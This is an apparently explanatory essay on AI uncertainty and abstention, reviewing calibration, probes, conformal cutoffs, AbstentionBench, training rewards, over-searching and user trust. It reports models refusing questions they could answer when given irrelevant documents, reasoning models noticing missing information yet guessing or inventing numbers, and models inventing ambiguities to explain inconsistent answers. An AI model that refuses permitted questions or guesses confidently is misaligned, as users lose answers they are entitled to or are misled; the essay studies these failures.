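Asking a model to state its confidence as a number helps somewhat in identifying likely errors. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) reports that chat models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023) reports that the stated numbers mostly fell between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. If most answers come with "90%" or "95%", a designer can lower the average but can't tell which of the 90% answers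 to withhold. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will also probably report high confidence in that answer.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally to predict whether its answer will be right. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many questions with known answers, records its internal activity, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains the classifier to predict those marks. Running the probe adds almost no computation to a reply. But building it requires marked data and access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

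*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trained probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to sort true statements from false ones. They were 71% to 83% accurate, depending on the model. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) found that probes often transferred badly between kinds of task, so a probe trained on trivia may be little use for detecting errors about drug doses.

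Still, probes seem the most promising of these signals for catching consistent errors, because they learn from answers marked right or wrong, and those marks bring in information from outside the model. If a model often gets a certain kind of question wrong with full confidence, a probe can learn that pattern, provided the training questions include it. Orgad and colleagues found cases in which the model's internal activity pointed to the right answer while the model kept giving a wrong one. A probe loses this advantage if it is trained to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, which some researchers do to avoid marking answers. Such a probe needs less computation than taking ten samples, but it learns to rate a repeated mistake as low risk.

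### From a score to a guaranteed error rate

A designer can use conformal methods to turn any of these scores into a cutoff that limits the error rate. These methods rely on a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers that were not used to build the score.

Suppose she has 199 such questions and wants at most 10% of future questions to get a wrong answer. She runs the assistant on all of them and lowers the cutoff as far as she can while

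(wrong answers above the cutoff + 1) / (199 + 1) ≤ 0.10

She can therefore let through 19 wrong answers but not 20. The extra 1 allows for a possible mistake on the next question, which she hasn't seen. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result, which holds because lowering the cutoff never reduces the number of wrong answers let through. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Yadkori and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models, using agreement among sampled answers as the score.

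The limit applies to all questions, including those the assistant doesn't answer. If the assistant answers 40% of questions and gets 10% of all questions wrong, a quarter of its answers are wrong. Limiting the share of wrong answers among those it gives needs a different calculation. One way is to fix the cutoff in advance and grade a fresh batch of answers above it. If all 59 answers in a batch are right, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such answers are wrong, because a 5% error rate would produce 59 right answers in a row less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048).

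The guarantee holds even for a useless score, but the assistant must then decline many questions. If 40% of its drafts are wrong and the score doesn't separate them from the correct ones, it can answer only a quarter of questions while keeping wrong answers to 10% of all questions. Consistent errors also force it to decline more often, because they get high scores and can be excluded only by raising the cutoff, which excludes correct answers too. If 12% of all questions get a wrong answer with the highest possible score, the assistant can meet the 10% limit only by answering nothing.

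The bound fails when new questions differ from the calibration set. Suppose 90% of questions are everyday ones and the model gets 5% of them wrong, while the other 10% are rare and it gets half of them wrong. The overall error rate is 9.5%, within the limit. If rare questions grow to half the traffic, the rate rises to 27.5%, even though the model hasn't changed. An average can also hide a very high error rate for one group of users. A model update, a faulty answer key, or adjusting the cutoff after seeing how it performs also breaks the guarantee. For a public chatbot, whose questions change every week, I'd treat the bound as a target that needs regular checking.

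### A default of "can't answer"

To act on a signal of doubt, a model needs some mechanism that connects the signal to its reply. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found part of such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now old model. They broke the model's activity down into features, which are patterns that respond to recognisable concepts, and traced how the features affect one another.

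By default, a user's question switches on a group of features that represent "can't answer". Features that respond to familiar names switch that group off. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name suppressed the default and the model answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, the default stayed on and the model answered that it didn't know. They then forced the familiarity features on, and the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

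A model can recognise a name without having learned the fact it is asked for. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. It probably recognised his name, which switched off its default of declining to answer, but hadn't learned which papers he wrote. If this is how such errors arise, a question about a rare side effect of a famous drug is riskier than one about an obscure drug.

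Lindsey and colleagues' tracing gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this is probably just part of what happens. But *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) found similar features in Google's Gemma models. Adjusting those features could make a model refuse questions about familiar people or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

### Do tests teach models to guess?

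Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason why models produce falsehoods at all, and a separate reason why post-training doesn't remove them. The statistical part compares writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. In their simplest case, without prompts, they prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model would be wrong if it were used to judge whether statements are valid, when half are valid and half are errors. V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration.

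For example, each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so V/E is tiny. No pattern lets a model work out a birthday it hasn't seen, so its judgement of whether a given date is correct is close to a coin toss. The bound doubles that misjudgement rate of about one half, giving an error rate near 100% for such birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An assistant can escape the bound by always saying "I don't know", because it is then badly calibrated as a predictor of text and δ is large. The theorem therefore doesn't make wrong answers inevitable after post-training.

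They argue that models keep guessing because of how tests are scored. Suppose one model knows 60 answers out of 100 and admits that it doesn't know the rest. A second model knows the same 60, guesses the other 40 and gets 10 of those right. If the test marks answers only as right or wrong, the guesser scores 70 and the first model scores 60. Under their proposed penalty, with a threshold of 75%, each mistake loses 3 points, so the guesser scores −20 and the first model still scores 60.

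Nine of the ten tests, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but Kalai and colleagues suspect that its marking guide still ranks "I don't know" below a passable answer with invented facts. They want the penalty added to these existing tests, because a few separate tests of hallucination won't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

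The argument is weakest in the step from tests to training. It shows that guessing raises a test score, but includes no experiment in which changing the scoring changed a model. The penalty experiment by He and colleagues fills part of this gap, since their model abstained more often as the threshold rose. But they changed the training reward, which a company could do without waiting for any leaderboard to change. The tests may therefore matter mainly because companies want to do well on them.

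Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. They ignore how bad an error is, and they don't suit a long biography with one false sentence among fifty true ones. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a model with search still has an incentive to guess when it finds nothing useful.

### AbstentionBench and the trouble with reasoning

AbstentionBench, which includes the example of the dog on prednisone, tests how models handle questions that can't be answered as written. Kirichenko and colleagues built it from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others omit a necessary fact or don't make clear what the user wants. For some of the maths and science questions, the researchers took an ordinary problem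 and deleted everything before the final question. For example, "Anna has 12 apples and eats 5. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?"

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not. It agreed with human markers 88% of the time, so small differences between the tested models mean little. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

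Across the 20 models, all from 2024 and early 2025, recall ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to near zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Size hardly mattered, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters doing about equally well. Better accuracy didn't reliably help either, since more accurate models abstained better on the cut-down school maths problems but worse on questions whose answers had changed since training.

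In the most discussed result, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they reply, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. Giving one of them more room to reason improved its accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The working often contained doubts that the final answer left out, and in one case a model invented a missing number and continued.

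Both reasoning models learned mainly by imitating worked examples, so the comparison is weaker evidence about models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and gets a reward for good ones. Two other results bear on such models. In Tülu, an open series of models, abstention got worse after a training stage that rewarded checkable correct answers, which fits the incentive argument. But varying how hard OpenAI's o1 reasoned gave mixed results.

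A prompt describing when to abstain made models abstain more often when they should, without many more needless abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying problem, but a designer can add such a prompt in minutes.

A later study, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding on newer, mostly small open models. It compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning versions. The reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining, while the non-reasoning versions were better at abstaining, even though the models were told that information might be missing. The difference came from four of the six pairs.

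They also gave 24 of the questions to people and analysed the replies of the 83 who passed an attention check. People recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The models wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. They typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of that reasoning, which suggests that they often identified the problem but kept going.

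### How often do the latest models guess?

For models from late 2026, the best figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from a firm that compares AI models. It contains 3,000 questions in areas such as law, health and software, and models answer them without any tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is

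wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

or the share of the questions a model didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of holding back. A model that got 99 questions out of 100 right and guessed wrongly on the last would have a rate of 100%.

| Model and reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% |
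| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

The two GPT figures are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Google's models leave questions unanswered far more often, which raises the question of how many of those they would have answered correctly.

Readers can work this out from the firm's other scores, including its net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and left about 37% unanswered or partly answered.

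| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Unanswered or partial | 10% | 37% |
| Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | 76% | 93% |

Carbon gives about 9 fewer right answers and about 17 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. This is a net benefit whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

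The rates have changed quickly. Soon after the test's launch in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, mostly because of its accuracy (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate on the earlier version of the test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis has since removed some questions, added others and corrected ambiguous ones.

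This test is also a partial exception to the claim that leaderboards reward guessing. In the firm's overall index, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% and avoiding wrong guesses for 5%. A model that knows 60% of the answers and abstains on the rest earns 11 of those 15 points. If it guessed on the rest and got a quarter of them right, it would earn only 7. However, 5% is small compared with the rest of the index, where admitting ignorance mostly earns nothing.

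### Training a model to stop

Since reasoning models often notice missing information early, Tsvilodub and colleagues tried rewarding them for stopping there. Their method gives each attempt at a question the reward

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here acc is 1 if the model answers or abstains correctly, and 0 otherwise. The working has n sentences, and k is the position of the first one that mentions missing information, as judged by another language model. The last term therefore penalizes the share of the working that comes after that sentence.

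Suppose a model notices at sentence 5 that a problem lacks a number.

| What the model does next | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reasons on to sentence 20, then guesses | 0.125 |
| Reasons on to sentence 20, then abstains | 0.625 |
| Stops at sentence 8 and abstains | 0.8125 |

The working got shorter, and the first mention of the gap stayed in about the same place or moved earlier. This is evidence against one way a model could cheat, which is to mention the gap later instead of stopping sooner.

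The researchers trained four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on a mix of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. Abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer, rose by 0.175 on average in the main results (the summary gives the gain as 14.7%). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03, and the models' reasoning became 44% shorter.

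A simpler reward, based only on whether the model answered or abstained correctly, also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by just 0.02. The penalty for surplus reasoning therefore seems more useful for saving computation than for teaching models when to abstain. Much of the gain in abstention probably came from including unanswerable questions in training and rewarding the right response to them. A simple penalty on length shortened the reasoning even further but lowered accuracy by 0.09. The test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so the gains may be smaller on other questions.

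This reward suits questions with something missing. For questions that have an answer the model may not know, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the model to state a confidence q along with its answer, and give it

r = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.09 at 30%. The expected reward is highest when q equals the model's true chance p of being right, and it is then p², so the model still gains by finding better answers. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the expected calibration error was 37 points after ordinary right-or-wrong training and 3 points with this reward, at about the same accuracy. Because the reward depends on an answer key, the model can also learn to lower its confidence on kinds of questions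 that it consistently gets wrong, as long as the training set includes them.

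## When should an assistant search or ask a question first?

When an assistant is unsure, it should search if it hasn't learned a published fact, ask the user if they have left something out, and abstain if nobody knows the answer.

| Question | What is missing | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| "Who played Benjamin Pierce on the TV series M\*A\*S\*H?" | A fact the model may not have learned | Search |
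| "What is the capital of Georgia?" | Whether the user means the country or the US state | Ask |
| "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" | An event that hasn't happened yet | Abstain |

The television question comes from *MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2026), and the questions about Georgia and the World Cup come from *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026).

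An assistant can't choose the right action from low confidence alone. Asking the user for the actor's name is pointless because she can't supply it. A search for Georgia's capital finds good evidence for both Tbilisi and Atlanta, so it doesn't settle which Georgia the user means. A search for the winner of the 2030 World Cup finds plenty of pages about the tournament, and a model may mistake somebody's prediction for the result.

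### Charging a model for each search

MASH is a training method that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when a search is worth making. Each attempt at a question earns

reward = accuracy × search penalty

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The search penalty is a multiplier between 0 and 1 that shrinks if the attempt used more searches than it needed. Gul and colleagues estimate the number needed by having the model attempt each question several times and taking the fewest searches used in any correct attempt.

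Suppose one attempt names the actor correctly from memory and another does so after one search. The attempt from memory scores 1. The attempt that searched scores 0.90 under the most lenient of the three penalties, 0.5 or 0.8 (depending on the dataset) under a harsher one, and 0 under the strictest. If no attempt succeeds from memory, a correct answer after one search scores 1.

A perfectly trained model would answer from memory only if its chance of being right was higher than the best average reward it could get by searching. If searching would earn 0.4 on average, the model should answer from memory whenever it is more than 40% likely to be right. The designer therefore sets the confidence cutoff indirectly, by choosing the penalty for searching.

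Harsh penalties made training unstable. Under the strictest one, the model stopped searching on two of the three datasets. Gul and colleagues prevented this with a short warm-up, in which the model imitated 1,000 worked examples from each dataset. The number of searches in each example was chosen at random, from zero to two. About 35% of the examples ended in a wrong answer, but this did no harm because they were only meant to show the model different ways of searching.

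A designer can give the trained model a search tool to look up information it lacks, or run it without one. In the second case, the program stops the model as soon as it tries to search and treats the attempt as "I don't know".

Gul and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on each dataset separately. Natural Questions contains questions that a single passage can answer. HotPotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA contain multi-hop questions, which require combining facts, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born. The baselines were a model trained without search, a model that could search without penalty (Search-R1) and an earlier method that also penalizes searches (OTC). The table gives accuracy, with the average number of searches in brackets.

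| Method | Natural Questions | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 26.0% (0) | 26.5% (0) | 9.2% (0) |
| Search-R1 | 57.3% (1.0) | 56.3% (3.0) | 45.4% (3.0) |
| OTC | 58.9% (1.0) | 44.8% (0.8) | 39.6% (1.6) |
| MASH, strictest penalty | 56.4% (0.6) | 53.3% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.6) |

On the multi-hop questions, MASH beat OTC by 8.6 and 6.6 points. On Natural Questions it was 2.5 points less accurate, but it answered 36% of the questions without searching, while OTC searched for every one.

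Much of the multi-hop gain seems to come from better searching rather than better self-knowledge. On HotPotQA, OTC made exactly one search for 80% of the questions, while MASH made two or more for 36% of them. The gain was smaller, averaging 3 points, on two other models, one larger and one newer.

With the search tool removed, MASH answered 29% of the HotPotQA questions and got 60% of those right. Gul and colleagues compared it with a model they had trained directly to abstain, using a record of which questions it could answer. MASH abstained on 91% of the questions the original model always got wrong, compared with 86% for the directly trained model. But it also abstained on 31% of the questions the original model always got right, compared with 12% for the directly trained model. The advantage of MASH is that nobody has to establish beforehand which questions the model can answer.

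The method failed when the researchers replaced the search engine with a helper that always gave the right answer. Every model learned to ask for help every time, even under the strictest penalty. Anyone who trains a model this way to defer to a very accurate expert may run into the same problem.

The three datasets also include an answer to every question. A model trained on them learns to search when it can't recall an answer, but gets no practice with questions that searching can't answer.

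### Searching for answers that don't exist

Over-searching means continuing to search when more searching no longer produces more correct responses. Xie and colleagues measured it with 1,188 questions, half of them answerable. They matched the two halves for length and subject so that a model couldn't spot the unanswerable questions by their style. For example, they paired the unanswerable "How many eggs do tigers lay?" with an answerable question about how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. A response counts as correct if it answers an answerable question correctly or abstains on an unanswerable one. Requests for clarification and essential caveats count as abstentions, as they do in AbstentionBench.

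The researchers also calculated how much computing each correct response required:

tokens per correct response = (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) / correct responses

Each quantity is summed over all the questions, and the weights reflect typical prices. If an assistant writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches twice for each of ten replies, the numerator is 17,000. If six of the replies are correct, the result is 17,000 divided by six, or about 2,833. Extra searches that don't fix any mistakes raise the result.

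They ran nine models with and without search.

| Average over nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Abstentions on unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Tokens per correct response | 382 | 765 |

These changes are a gain of 13.3 percentage points in accuracy and a loss of 7.0 points in abstention. The paper reports them in relative terms, as 24.0% and 12.8%.

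The average also overstates the loss for most models. One small model, Hermes3-3B, fell from 61% to 28%, while the other eight lost about 2.5 points on average. The nine models' individual figures average 53.6% without search, not 54.7%, so the overall loss may be nearer 6 points. If every correct response counts equally, search does more good than harm unless about two thirds or more of users' questions are unanswerable.

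Further searches soon stop helping. When Xie and colleagues raised the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19 searches, accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven and then levelled off. The model kept getting worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions, and the computation used per correct response kept rising.

One reason may be that people seldom write pages to say that something is unknown. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Models abstained on 89% to 99% of the questions when all the retrieved documents indicated this, but on only 16% to 20% when all of them seemed to support an answer. Some of this difference may come from the questions, since a famous unsolved problem is easy to recognise and well documented.

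The researchers then tried four fixes on six of the models.

| Fix | Right answers | Abstentions | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Tell the model that it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Show it examples of abstaining | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Have it first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Add documents indicating that there is no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

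The three prompt changes raised abstention by 11.5 points on average and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than 2 points. They also used less computing, so they are worth trying. Adding documents gained only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search tool ranked them too low. Even with the best prompt, models answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

### When the documents don't contain the answer

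A search can also fail on a question the model could have answered from memory. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* by giving Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, simple factual questions with different sets of documents. They measured over-refusal, the share of questions the model refused even though it could have answered correctly.

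| Documents | Over-refusal | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41% |
| Ten irrelevant | 35.5% | 17% |
| One relevant and nine irrelevant | 0% | 86% |

With ten irrelevant documents, the model refused 35.5% of the questions it knew the answer to and, the results imply, about 37% of those it didn't. The irrelevant text made it refuse more often without making it any better at choosing which questions to refuse.

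Training a model to decline can make this worse. Zhou and colleagues tried R-tuning, which teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong, and over-refusal with irrelevant documents rose to 68%. Training on prompts that contained irrelevant documents worked better. It lowered over-refusal to 27% and raised the share of correct responses from 29% to 62%. But this model sometimes refused even when it had a relevant document, and its share of correct responses in that setting fell from 86% to 79%.

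They had more success by measuring the model's uncertainty both with and without the documents. The system uses both measurements to decide whether to rely on memory, rely on the documents or consider abstaining. For the model trained with irrelevant documents, this method gave 18% over-refusal and 73% correct responses, compared with 46% and 67% for a plain uncertainty cutoff. The main test supplied only irrelevant documents, so the benefit in ordinary use may be smaller.

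Another option is to check whether the documents could answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definitive answer. A passage that says only that Ali lives in Paris isn't sufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, applied this definition correctly in 93% of 115 test cases without seeing the right answers.

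An assistant shouldn't abstain every time the context is insufficient. The models in the study still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, often because they had learned the answer, or the missing part of it, in training. Joren and colleagues therefore used the sufficiency label together with the model's own confidence to predict which answers were wrong, and withheld those most likely to be. This improved accuracy on the questions the models did answer by up to 2–10%, depending on the model. The gain was over 10% for Google's Gemma 27B on HotPotQA when it answered only the questions with the lowest predicted risk of error. On a harder dataset, where Gemma got just 18% right, the sufficiency label didn't improve accuracy.

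They also found that models abstained less when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%. The 100% rate probably reflects the prompt more than Gemini's knowledge. Both this drop and Qwen's over-refusal, which looks like the opposite, could come from models reacting to the presence of documents without properly checking whether they answer the question. Whether a model answers too often or too rarely may depend on the prompt and on how relevant the documents look.

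### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

In the over-searching study, models did worst on questions with missing context. They abstained on 28% of these without search and 22% with it.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models overlook ambiguity or notice it and answer anyway. They took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection based on real Google searches. Of these, 575 had more than one reading. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because several films have an Annie. Ten older models answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each was ambiguous.

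When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the ten models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when they had to answer the ambiguous questions, no model asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them, and GPT-4.1 asked on only 0.3%. Giving the models relevant passages made eight of them ask less often and none ask more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. However, the passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%.

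The headline figures overstate how well these models recognised ambiguity, because the models also labelled clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4.1 recognised 75.5% of the ambiguous questions but mislabelled 52% of the clear ones. If it had asked for clarification whenever it labelled a question ambiguous, it would have needlessly asked about half the users with clear questions. Simply telling a model to act on its judgement of ambiguity is therefore a poor solution.

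### Choosing between asking and abstaining

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, let the model examine a sample of its own answers before it replies. They call this belief-augmented generation, and it works as follows:

1. The model answers the question ten times, with some randomness.
2. A new prompt gives it the question, its ten answers and instructions for interpreting them.
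3. The model chooses whether to answer, ask or abstain, and writes its reply.
4. If it asks and the user replies, it can repeat the process, this time choosing only between answering and abstaining.

A designer can't tell from semantic entropy alone whether a model should ask a question or abstain. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Georgia ten times and answers Tbilisi six times and Atlanta four times. The answers differ because "Georgia" can mean the country or the US state, so the model should ask which one the user means. Now suppose that six answers put somebody's birthday on 3 July and four put it on 15 June. A person has only one birthday, so the model should abstain. Semantic entropy is 0.97 bits in both cases.

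Baan and colleagues tested the method on 1,832 AmbigQA questions with six models, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to play a user with a particular meaning in mind. By default, the models asked or abstained on only 3% of questions. With the repeated version of the method and the best of three prompts for each model, selective accuracy, which excludes questions the model abstained on, rose by 18.5 points on average. For the Qwen models, most of the gain came from abstaining. Picking the best prompt after seeing the results also inflates the gain somewhat.

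The sampled answers helped some models much more than others. Qwen3-14B scored 40.1% by default, 42.8% with a prompt that only described the three actions, and 63.8% when it also had its sampled answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.1%, 67.4% and 69.8% in the same three conditions, so most of its gain came from the prompt describing the actions.

Models using this method were still poor at deciding when to ask. Depending on the model, 55% to 64% of the questions they chose to clarify were ambiguous, compared with 52% to 55% of those they answered directly. They sometimes invented an ambiguity to explain their own inconsistent answers, for example by assuming a film had adaptations that don't exist.

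*What Is a Clarification?*, from October 2026, describes CircleClar, a method that can filter out such inventions. The model lists possible answers, then writes a more specific question to match each one. For "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?", it might list Sterling Holloway and Scarlett Johansson, then write one question about the 1967 film and another about the 2016 film. It answers each new question ten times and keeps a listed answer if at least six of the ten replies match it. If it keeps no answers, the assistant should abstain. If it keeps one, the assistant should give that answer, and if it keeps several, the assistant should ask the user which meaning they intended.

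The researchers tested how often CircleClar found exactly the set of valid answers that a model could reliably give. On 100 carefully checked ambiguous questions, it succeeded on 54% with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 31% for the best rival method. With the stronger GPT-5.5, the rival led 50% to 35%. CircleClar was best at choosing among the three actions in most settings, while belief-augmented generation often picked the same action almost every time. However, the researchers determined the correct action with a similar test of whether the model could recover each answer, which probably favours CircleClar.

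The method also needs a lot of computing. With three possible answers, the default settings require six lists, three new questions and 30 replies, plus further calls to compare the answers.

A more serious problem is that CircleClar misses readings the model hasn't learned. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film would answer "Scarlett Johansson", which is wrong for someone who has just watched the 1967 one. A quick search could reveal the older film, so for questions like this an assistant may do best to search for other readings and then ask the user which one they meant.

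### What searching cannot repair

Even a well-timed search can return an outdated source. When Xie and colleagues replaced a 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018, accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 71.1%. Many of these questions came from older collections, so few of the answers had probably changed between 2018 and 2025. Old sources would do more damage to answers about a drug dose that has since changed, and a reader couldn't tell from an old leaflet that the dose had later been revised.

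False sources can pass the sufficiency check, because Joren and colleagues require only that a context support a plausible answer. A page that gives the wrong birthday is sufficient for a question about that birthday. Their definition treats contradictory documents as insufficient, which gives an assistant a reason to hold back when sources conflict, but models don't reliably do this by themselves. In the over-searching study, open web search produced the highest accuracy on answerable questions, 72.3%, and the lowest rate of abstention on unanswerable ones, 46.5%. Xie and colleagues suspect that mixed signals from different websites make it harder for a model to identify unanswerable questions.

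Irrelevant text can also make a model overconfident. Zhou and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). They measured confidence by how much the model's repeated answers agreed. On English questions, a Llama model's Brier score was 0.127 without documents and 0.026 when one of ten documents was relevant, but 0.192 when all ten were irrelevant. A confidence cutoff set using questions with good documents will therefore let through more wrong answers when a search finds nothing useful.

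## Do people act correctly on a stated doubt?

An assistant that can't resolve a doubt by searching or asking a question can still answer and state the doubt. In the earlier example about a dog's tablets, doing so was better than declining only if a large enough share of users, k, then checked the answer. Many experiments measure something easier, such as how much people trust an answer. Lower trust in a doubtful answer doesn't always lead to a better decision, and it is useful only when it does.

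### Pilots and an icing aid

Some of the best evidence that a stated doubt can help comes from a flight simulator. Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, in which the iced surface stops producing enough lift. Pilots usually recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and from a tail stall by raising it, so a wrong guess about where the ice is can make the stall worse.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with a computer aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Fifteen knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other fifteen saw its confidence update as they flew. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more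 precisely.

A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 80% of the time has the same reason to follow it on every approach. If she can also see the aid's confidence for each approach, such as 50% on one and 95% on the next, she knows when to watch for signs that it is wrong.

How the aid phrases its output matters too. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the problem, and nine had a command display that told them what to do. Correct information from either display helped, but wrong information made pilots do worse than those with no aid. The harm was greatest with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing.

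One likely reason is that a pilot who reads "ice on the tail" can compare it with how the aircraft is behaving, while a pilot told to raise the nose can easily skip that check. By the same reasoning, "the label dose is 5 mg per kg" gives a dog owner more to check than "give her 50 mg", though neither experiment tested written advice of this kind.

Unlike most chatbot users, these pilots were experts and soon saw whether their response was working. If it wasn't, they could try the opposite one.

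### What people believe about a chatbot's answer

A chatbot's user mostly has to judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. The 301 participants saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from its word probabilities and didn't show to the participants.

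The study compared people's estimates of the model's accuracy with the model's own confidence. The calibration gap is how much less closely people's estimates match the model's real accuracy. The discrimination gap is how much worse people are at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table shows discrimination as the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Model's own confidence | People reading its normal explanations |
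|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Given one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time, whereas the models' own confidence was higher for the right one at least 75% of the time. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. With GPT-3.5, the expected calibration error of people's estimates was about 29 points. These models are old, but the same problem arises in stronger models whenever their wording doesn't reflect their confidence.

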